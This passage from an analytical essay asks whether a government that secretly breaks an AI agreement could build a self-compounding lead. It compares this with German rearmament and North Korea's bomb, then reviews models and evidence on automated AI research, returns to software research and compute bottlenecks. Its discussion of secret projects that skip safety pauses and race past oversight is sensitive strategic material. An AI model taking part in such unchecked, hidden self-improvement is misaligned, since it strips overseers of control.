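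It is harder to say how much of that safety comes from the bomb. The United States had already decided against attacking in 1994, when North Korea had at most enough plutonium for a bomb or two. The weapons have not given North Korea control over South Korea or brought in much money. By the end of 2005 the United States, Japan and South Korea had put about $2.4 billion into the 1994 deal, mostly for reactors that were never finished. After the first test, North Korea got back $25 million in frozen funds, received more fuel oil and came off two American sanctions lists.

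Violating the NPT left North Korea cut off from the world economy. A writer for the Hoover Institution accepted this, and so went too far in arguing that the country had violated the treaty "with impunity". Koch and colleagues found that UN sanctions had ended most of North Korea's foreign business by 2018. The country is not completely isolated, though. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) carried a report of a visit to Pyongyang by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

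### Thresholds and head starts

North Korea gained by crossing a threshold. Its first few bombs changed what an attacker had to fear, even though they were a tiny fraction of the American arsenal. Suppose that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each North Korean warhead before launch, independently of the others. If there are n warheads, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

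The chance is 10 percent for one warhead, 65 percent for ten, 88 percent for twenty and more than 99 percent for sixty. The first twenty warheads raise it by 88 percentage points and the next forty by only 12. A compounding advantage would instead bring small gains at first and larger ones later.

Owning bombs also does little to speed up the making of more, which limits North Korea's advantage. Kim has promised "exponential" growth, but the estimates published by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, rose from 30 warheads in 2023 to 60 in 2026, or about ten a year. The true number is uncertain, and Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, reported a think tank's much higher figures, which allow for 400 warheads by 2040. Even that would mean adding fewer than 20 a year. To go faster, North Korea needs more plants, and the Congressional Research Service's *North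 Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* quotes American military intelligence as saying that it is probably building another enrichment plant.

A first bomb may indirectly help a country build more by deterring attacks on the factories that make them. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Nobody has bombed the plants of North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. But this protection is a one-time gain and doesn't make the centrifuges run any faster.

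Germany gained a head start, and other violators have also prepared quietly before moving fast. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, borrow three terms from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A country is "hedging" when it builds up skills under civilian cover, "hiding" when it works on weapons in secret, and "sprinting" when it races for them openly. Governments switch between these strategies as the risk of detection changes. Germany hedged with Lufthansa and hid at Lipetsk before it sprinted. North Korea hid its enrichment and kept its frozen reactors intact, which let it sprint when the deal broke down.

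Preparation of this kind can be worth much more than it costs. If a country's factories will eventually make 1,000 tanks a year, and secret work lets them start two years sooner, the head start is 2,000 tanks, even if the secret programme itself built only four. In this sense, hidden know-how multiplied what Germany got for its spending after 1933.

The head start still does not compound, because the extra tanks do not help Germany design or build tanks any faster. A rival that also makes 1,000 tanks a year stays 2,000 behind, and one that makes 1,500 catches up in four years. Germany came closer to compounding when it seized Czech arms factories in 1939 and used Czech tanks against France the next year. But it had to conquer a country openly to do this, and Britain and France responded by promising to defend Poland.

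### What the record leaves out

Historians can study only the violations that were discovered, often partly by luck. In 1927 the bankruptcy of a German film company exposed the German navy's secret funds. The fullest evidence comes from governments that later collapsed or lost a war. The German navy wrote a history of its fight against the Treaty of Versailles, which prosecutors used as evidence at Nuremberg. A government that cheated successfully and is still in power has no reason to open its files, so the known cases probably include too many failures.

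Violations that remain secret would raise the average gain substantially only if they brought far larger gains than the known ones. Suppose that ten known violations brought an average gain of 1 and that five others remain secret. The secret ones would have to average 58 to bring the average across all 15 to 20. Although a government could hide a stockpile that it kept as insurance and never used, it could hardly hide that it had come to dominate its rivals.

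The record also leaves out violations that governments considered and dropped. Koch and colleagues concede that their four cases might look like a "skewed sample" because all of them involve cheating, but they answer that agreements nobody broke are rare. Even so, a treaty that one party broke in a small way may still have stopped a much larger violation. Rivals watch most closely where a violation would bring the largest gains, so the violations that did happen may be the less valuable ones. But governments are also more likely to cheat when they expect to gain, which biases the record in the other direction. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

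A more serious difficulty is that many gains were small because rivals responded. Germany cut its army to 100,000 men only after the Allies threatened to occupy more of its territory. When the inspectors left in early 1927, weapons research picked up and Krupp's secret designers moved back to the firm's main works in Essen. Iraq might have had a bomb in the 1990s without the war and the inspections that followed. The small gains in such cases partly reflect other countries' efforts to limit them, so they are a weaker guide to what the weapons would have been worth if nobody had acted.

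### How much of the rule survives?

Well-armed states that cheated against well-armed rivals gained little, but Germany and North Korea did better, partly because they started from a much lower level. The Treaty of Versailles had kept Germany's forces far below what its industry could support, and North Korea had no nuclear weapons, so each had a lot to gain by cheating.

Germany and North Korea also cared more about the outcome than the countries trying to stop them. Koch and colleagues found this imbalance in most of their cases and thought it might be the most important cause of violations. By 1927, Britain and France were tired of enforcing Versailles, while most Germans still thought the treaty unjust. North Korea's leaders believed their government's survival was at stake, while Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in what North Korea did. In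 the earlier formula, G was large and L was small.

The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. No known weapons violation produced a gain that sped up its own growth. But some bounded gains were very large, and rivals did not always offset them. Other countries can deter North Korea from using its bombs, but they have not made it give them up. It took a world war to undo German rearmament. Anyone who argues that secret AI would bring a larger gain than secret weapons did has to compare that gain with the gain from a first nuclear bomb as well as from an unfinished radar.

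Germany and North Korea also made their largest gains after they stopped hiding their violations. Germany announced its rearmament more than four years before World War II, and North Korea left the NPT more than three years before its first nuclear test. Their rivals had time to act and mostly chose not to. A government that kept an AI project secret until nobody could stop it would be doing something neither country did.

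## How could a secret lead in AI grow by itself?

Unlike missiles, AI models already do part of the research that produces their successors. If they could do all of it, a government might use a small secret lead to build a larger one. This is the second premise of the argument that secretly breaking an AI agreement would be unusually rewarding. It could be false even if AI becomes excellent at research, because a lead grows by itself only if AI models get better at research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder.

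### From better software to more researchers

AI software can improve greatly without new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, collects the evidence. Between 2012 and 2017, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition fell to one eighteenth of what it had been. For language models, the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be between 5 and 14 months.

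Suppose AI systems completely take over the search for such improvements. A developer first trains a model that can do the work of an AI researcher. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can then run many copies, probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model of early 2025. The copies look for better algorithms, training methods and data. When they find a way to run each copy on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Other discoveries make each copy a better researcher. The copies, now more numerous and better at research, then look for the next improvement.

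After this cycle, the developer has a larger research staff but the same building, chips and electricity bill. A weapons programme that wanted to double its staff would have to recruit, house and pay the new people.

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and the loop has to overcome this. Forethought illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

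Suppose the second doubling takes three papers instead of six. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. This is a small-scale software intelligence explosion. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has also doubled and so each doubling takes the same time.

### The returns parameter

Researchers express this contest as a single number, r, which measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, where cumulative effort means all the work done so far by anyone.

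If one doubling of effort brings r doublings of efficiency, then a single doubling of efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But the AI researchers are now twice as numerous and get through the work twice as fast. With chips fixed, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

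Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the multiplier is about 0.71, so the next two doublings take 4.2 and 3 months. If r is 1, the multiplier is 1 and every doubling takes six months. If r is 0.5, the multiplier is 2, and the next two doublings take 12 and 24 months.

The table shows how this affects a lead if a rival obeys an agreement for the first six months, then discovers the violation and starts the same loop from the same starting point with the same number of chips. Its figures are based on the assumption that software improves smoothly between doublings.

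| r | First three doublings | Violator's software after 12 months | Violator's software after 18 months | Violator's software compared with the rival's at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2 and 3 months | 5.8 times the start | 68 times the start | 12 times as efficient |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 4 times the start | 8 times the start | 2 times as efficient |
| 0.5 | 6, 12 and 24 months | 3 times the start | 4 times the start | 1.3 times as efficient |

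When the rival starts, the violator's software is twice as efficient as the rival's in all three cases. A year later it is 12 times as efficient if r is 2, still twice as efficient if r is 1, and only a third more efficient if r is 0.5. The relative lead therefore grows only when r is above 1. When r is below 1, the lead gradually shrinks, even if the rival has no more chips than the violator.

The first six months look the same in every row, so neither the violator nor a spy inside its laboratory could tell from the first doubling which case they were in.

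These figures exaggerate how sharply the cases differ. If r stayed at 2, the formula would predict infinite progress after about 20 months. That is impossible because there must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of chips, and r has to fall towards zero as researchers approach it. Hundreds of thousands of researchers working at once will also duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) allows for this by using 2^(p(1/r − 1)) as the multiplier, where p is smaller when extra researchers add less. If p were 0.5, the doublings would take 6, 5 and 4.2 months at r = 2, and 6, 8.5 and 12 months at r = 0.5. Progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, but more gently.

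The simple formula also leaves out the months it takes to train each new model. Forethought thinks this would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could make a training run three times shorter and still make the model ten times larger. The argument holds only if each run is shorter than the last, and Forethought accepts that shortening runs this way might not work.

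Even a loop that slows down could achieve a lot. Full automation might speed up research enough for the first doubling to take only a month. If r is 0.7, the first five doublings would then take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a 32-fold improvement in about ten months. If r is 3, the same improvement would take about ten weeks. A government that cheated would welcome either result. With r at 0.7, it would gain a large head start that rivals could eventually narrow, like the one Germany gained in the 1930s.

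### How Forethought estimated r

Dividing the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which research effort has grown gives an estimate of r. Computer algorithms in general improved by a median of about 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, so r is about 4. Forethought warns that this calculation is especially rough.

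A more careful analysis by the research group Epoch AI covered image recognition from 2012 to 2022 and measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other areas ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Forethought then adjusted these numbers by judgement. The measurements mostly left out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and Forethought judged that including them might double r. It judged that including entirely new abilities, which the measurements also left out, might double r again. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. Forethought then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers made all these past discoveries while their supply of chips was growing, and a loop on fixed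 chips would not have that help. Each adjustment is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

### How big an explosion?

The later Forethought paper simulates what would happen once AI can fully automate AI research. The simulation starts with a company that has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times the research labour. The company's supply of chips stays the same from then on.

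The results depend mainly on three inputs:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research.** The value of r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The room for improvement.** Software can become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

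Forethought ran the simulation many times with different values and estimated a chance of about 60 percent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months were about 40 and 10 percent. Here a year of progress means what developers recently achieved in a year from better software and more chips together. Three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a reasoning model of 2025. Forethought doubted that thirty years of progress could fit into one year without a completely new approach to AI.

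All these probabilities assume that full automation has already happened and that nobody pauses the work to check whether the new systems are safe. A secret government project might well skip such pauses.

Forethought says that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence its results, and that it does not put much faith in the exact numbers. It is least sure how far software can improve, which it calls a massive uncertainty. Its estimate of the initial speed-up rests partly on a survey of just five AI researchers, whose answers for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast.

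The paper also gives a chance of about 60 percent that progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump, and this follows almost entirely from the range chosen for r. The simulation spreads r evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, so each doubling within the range is equally likely and 58 percent of the values are above 1. If the true range were half as high, from 0.2 to 1.8, the share would fall to 27 percent, and if it were twice as high, the share would rise to 90 percent. Forethought's own adjustments to r were also about a factor of two, so the 60 percent figure mostly reflects its judgement about r.

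### Why the data cannot settle it

Critics have since argued that the data are too weak to show whether r is above or below 1. To estimate r for language models, analysts have to measure research effort, and they often count published papers on language processing. This leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that modern language models depend on and that owes much to work in computer vision. Analysts can count the staff and compute of AI companies instead, but then they miss academic research. That research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of total effort and raise the estimate of r.

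The answer depends on how an analyst weights compute and staff when combining them into one measure of research effort. Between late 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew roughly 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. If compute counts for two thirds, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and r is about 0.96. If the two count equally, effort grew about 2.9-fold a year and r is about 1.02. Progress from the feedback loop slows down when r is below 1 and speeds up when r is above 1, so the choice of weights is enough to change the result. Neither estimate accounts for the supply of chips ceasing to grow, which would lower r further.

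Estimates of software progress are no better, because they usually give an average rate over several years. Analysts therefore assume that progress was steady, although the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 may have sped it up.

The formula is also being used far outside the conditions it was developed for. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but a software intelligence explosion would multiply research labour hundreds of times over. The formula treats a smarter AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though a thousand mediocre mathematicians may never find a proof that one brilliant mathematician could. That could make the true r higher or lower than the estimates.

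Experiments would help more than further arguments about old data. For example, a company could randomly assign different compute budgets to groups of its researchers and count the useful discoveries each group made. But outsiders would need the company to publish the results. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the public evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. It concluded that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

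### How much AI research is already automated?

Some of those voluntary releases come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate, published in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, relies on ratings by the company's own models. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

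AI has advanced furthest in programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's securities filing in October put the September share above 90 percent. Claude is also getting better at choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

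None of these shares measures how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 percent at their usual speed, the whole would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people have to spend time correcting its work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the speed-up directly. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About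 Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the METR staff. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

This is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. In its public report in August, it said AI was not yet doubling the speed of research, but in the private version it put its central estimate just below a factor of 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

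Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, may instead have sped up Anthropic's progress, a year after they sped up OpenAI's. In response to the assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes, that OpenAI's models had shown a similar doubling of pace in 2024. Programming agents were too weak then to explain it, and Epoch AI found that the acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models. The main estimate also relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests, and the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

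That would be a one-time gain, not a feedback loop. It is a good explanation of why Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, when METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed. It is less clear that it explains why progress was still fast in October 2026. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up are redacted, so the public cannot choose between the two explanations with much confidence.

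### From faster staff to faster progress

Even if AI did double the pace, people disagree about how much it must have helped Anthropic's researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it must have sped them up about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

She starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast to double overall progress. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. Finding better software takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster, research labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to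 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of staff would double progress. Anthropic had earlier suggested that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, which Redwood Research calculates as a speed-up of about 40-fold. The gap between these estimates shows how little anyone knows about how research labour turns into AI progress, and r depends on that relationship.

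Employees' own reports do not establish how large the speed-up is. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her estimate. But METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty judging their own productivity.

A doubled pace is not enough to work out r either. If AI tools doubled researchers' productivity once and then stopped improving, progress would jump to a faster pace and later slow as discoveries got harder. If r were above 1, progress would keep accelerating even without new chips. These cases are hard to tell apart in Anthropic's recent history, because the company was adding chips throughout. According to nostalgebraist, its models' test scores suddenly began rising faster in late 2025 and then kept rising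 at a roughly steady rate. That is consistent with a single jump, but also with AI helping more and more, because, as Cotra argues, discoveries keep getting harder and even a steady pace may require growing help.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it might soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The loop is therefore partly running, but people still do essential work in it, and nobody has observed it running without them.

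### A stockpile does not build the next stockpile

In the AI loop, the software that researchers produce also does the work of producing the next version, whereas finished missiles don't help a factory make more. But this does not guarantee a compounding advantage. If r is 0.5, the violator's software in the earlier example reaches 2, 3 and 4 times its starting level after 6, 12 and 18 months, so it gains the same amount every six months, like a missile factory with a fixed output. If r is between 0.5 and 1, the software gains more in each period than in the last, but a rival running the same loop still narrows the relative gap. If r is above 1, the gap widens even if the rival has the same methods and the same number of chips.

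## Would a shortage of chips stop the growth?

The feedback loop gives a secret project more and better researchers but no more chips, which is the main technical objection to a software intelligence explosion. AI research is largely trial and error. Someone has an idea for a better training method, trains a model with it and checks whether the model has improved. A million AI researchers could think of a million ideas in an afternoon, but most of the ideas would have to wait until chips were free to test them.

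Developers already use most of their research compute for tests of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models and the rest went to experiments. A company that runs short of chips can buy more, but a secret project could not easily do so without being noticed.

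AI researchers would probably learn to waste fewer experiments, which would speed up progress for a while. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains why sceptics think this would not be enough. They argue that once every experiment is as well designed as it can be, the project can't test ideas any faster, and progress slows because discoveries keep getting harder.

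### How well can researchers replace chips?

The objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A delivery firm with one van gains a little from a second driver and nothing from a tenth, so vans and drivers are complements. A household can heat its home with either gas or electricity, so these are substitutes.

A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, covers both cases:

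Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, each measured relative to its present level, so each starts at 1. The weight α sets how much compute matters compared with labour, and Forethought assumes it is 0.5. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if ρ is above 0, which puts σ above 1, and complements if ρ is below 0.

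Complements produce a ceiling. Suppose that ρ is −0.2, compute stays at 1 and research labour grows without limit. As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

An unlimited supply of perfect researchers would therefore make software progress at most about 32 times as fast as it is today. The table gives the speeds for limited supplies and compares them with the speeds under two other values of ρ.

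| Research labour, compared with today | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

At the ceiling, progress would continue but stop accelerating, because extra AI researchers would make no difference. Even if r were 2, which would otherwise produce an explosion, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before, because it would need about 1.4 times as much work.

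Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling roughly between 2 and 100. A well-known estimate for American factories corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, or a ceiling of about 6.

A shortage of chips could prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. When ρ is 0, more labour always helps, but it helps less than it would if compute grew too. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute counts for two thirds of research effort. If so, doubling labour alone raises total effort by only about 26 percent (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). This cuts the effective value of r by two thirds, which puts all their estimates of r below 1.

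### Evidence from four companies' budgets

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on companies buying more of whatever becomes cheaper, if they can. The more strongly the ratio of compute to staff responds to their relative prices, the higher σ is.

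As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, staff took up a shrinking share of the companies' research spending. That share would have grown if the companies had been unable to replace staff with compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore first estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not cap the growth.

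Their second estimate accounts for AI models getting larger. Testing an idea on a model nearly as large as the company's best takes far more compute than it did ten years ago. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they had no substitute for large experiments. This estimate put σ at −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

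The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough or researchers need large ones. Falling prices have let companies run many more small experiments, but large ones have become more expensive.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They used the same ratio to measure the number of large experiments, so in effect they assumed this number never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. A year later, both joined Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the findings as inconclusive.

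Forethought has another argument against the second estimate. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were essential to software progress, that progress should have slowed, and it apparently hasn't. This argument is persuasive only if the measured progress came from research, and some of it may have come from the larger training runs.

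### Advances that need large training runs

One widely used estimate is that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by testing the period's main inventions separately. Those inventions and others described in earlier research added up to less than a hundredfold gain on small models.

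Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more as training runs get larger. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest standard of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a stricter one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, they could explain a gain of about 3,360 times. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For very small training runs, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20 times.

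Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for a project with a fixed supply of chips. In the usual model, capability equals algorithm quality (A) multiplied by training compute (T). If A and T are both 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 raises capability to 10,000. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them, so capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Capability again starts at 100, but raising A to 1,000 leaves it there. AI researchers could keep making discoveries that their project had too few chips to use.

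A small project might also fail to recognise these discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that works well at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make a small model worse.

This evidence has gaps. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may be where much of the progress came from. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Better data might also help a small project. For example, it could train a small model on a larger model's answers, though this is more useful for catching up with the larger model than for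 overtaking it.

Coming up with new ideas takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 inventions used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's.

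Barnett counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out failed attempts and much of the later large-scale testing. The hardware requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues, a typical invention in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That would still be far less hardware than developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

The findings of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible. The transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its benefit went to people with enough compute for large training runs. A secret project with a few thousand chips could probably come up with plenty of good ideas, but it would have more trouble benefiting from them.

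Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. A project that knew its supply was fixed would have reason to search instead for methods that work well in small runs, as some university researchers already do. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers some support for this. It finds that certain advances help at any scale and cites DeepSeek-V3 as a nearly leading model whose developers had limited hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that continued progress in algorithms would eventually let people train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. How soon that might happen depends on whether algorithms improve as fast at small scale as at large scale, which Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt.

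### Too many researchers at once

Some delays would remain even if chips were plentiful. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that hires more and more engineers to raise its productivity. No number of engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they have to design changes, install them, test them and then start again with what they have learned.

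AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but do not make each run much shorter. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results.

In most models of an intelligence explosion, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, but adding enough of them can still make research arbitrarily fast. Trammell argues that the speed of research has a limit at any given time, which rises only as people or AI systems invent better ways to organise research. If these methods improve as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, the limit makes no difference. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone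 has tried to measure which case applies.

Copies of an AI researcher start with the same knowledge and can share results instantly, so automating research may bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But the copies also share blind spots, so a hundred of them may all try the same approach and miss the same alternative.

A METR experiment found something like this on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a run. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The experiment tested one narrow task with the agents of mid-2026, so it is weak evidence about what more capable AI researchers could do.

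### Could the bottleneck come late?

Forethought accepts that chips may eventually limit progress but expects large gains first. It distrusts estimates of ρ from factories because they typically come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten.

The factory estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers of the same quality, but AIs that do research would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. A better researcher chooses more promising experiments and stops failing ones early, so it learns more from the same chips. Forethought cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if everyone in their field were as good as its best people instead of its average ones.

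Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a discovery halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the project can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. In the production function, this is like doubling both K and L, which doubles Y and raises the ceiling. This is probably the strongest reply to the objection, but it works only if experiments on fairly small models remain informative. If researchers must always test their ideas on models close to the largest they can train, better software does not help, because they will use it to train more capable models and their experiments will have to use more capable models too.

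Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because it judges a ceiling below 10, or even below 30, implausible given how many ways AI researchers could save compute. It concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The exact value within its preferred range matters more than Forethought suggests. Forethought thinks it matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but with 1,000 times the labour, research is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and only about 10 times as fast if it is −0.2.

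The two sides differ less in their estimates than in their arguments. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone will have the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. Epoch AI's writer, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of similar progress at about 15 percent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more recent estimate, in which an explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations. His model covers the chips that run the AI researchers but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so the figure is probably too high for a project short of either. He finds a likely bottleneck even in the chips that run the researchers. If AI learns to do more kinds of research without running more efficiently, a fixed set of chips has to cover more work and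 each task gets less compute. His central estimate for gains in running efficiency is 1.07, barely above the 1 needed for an explosion, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

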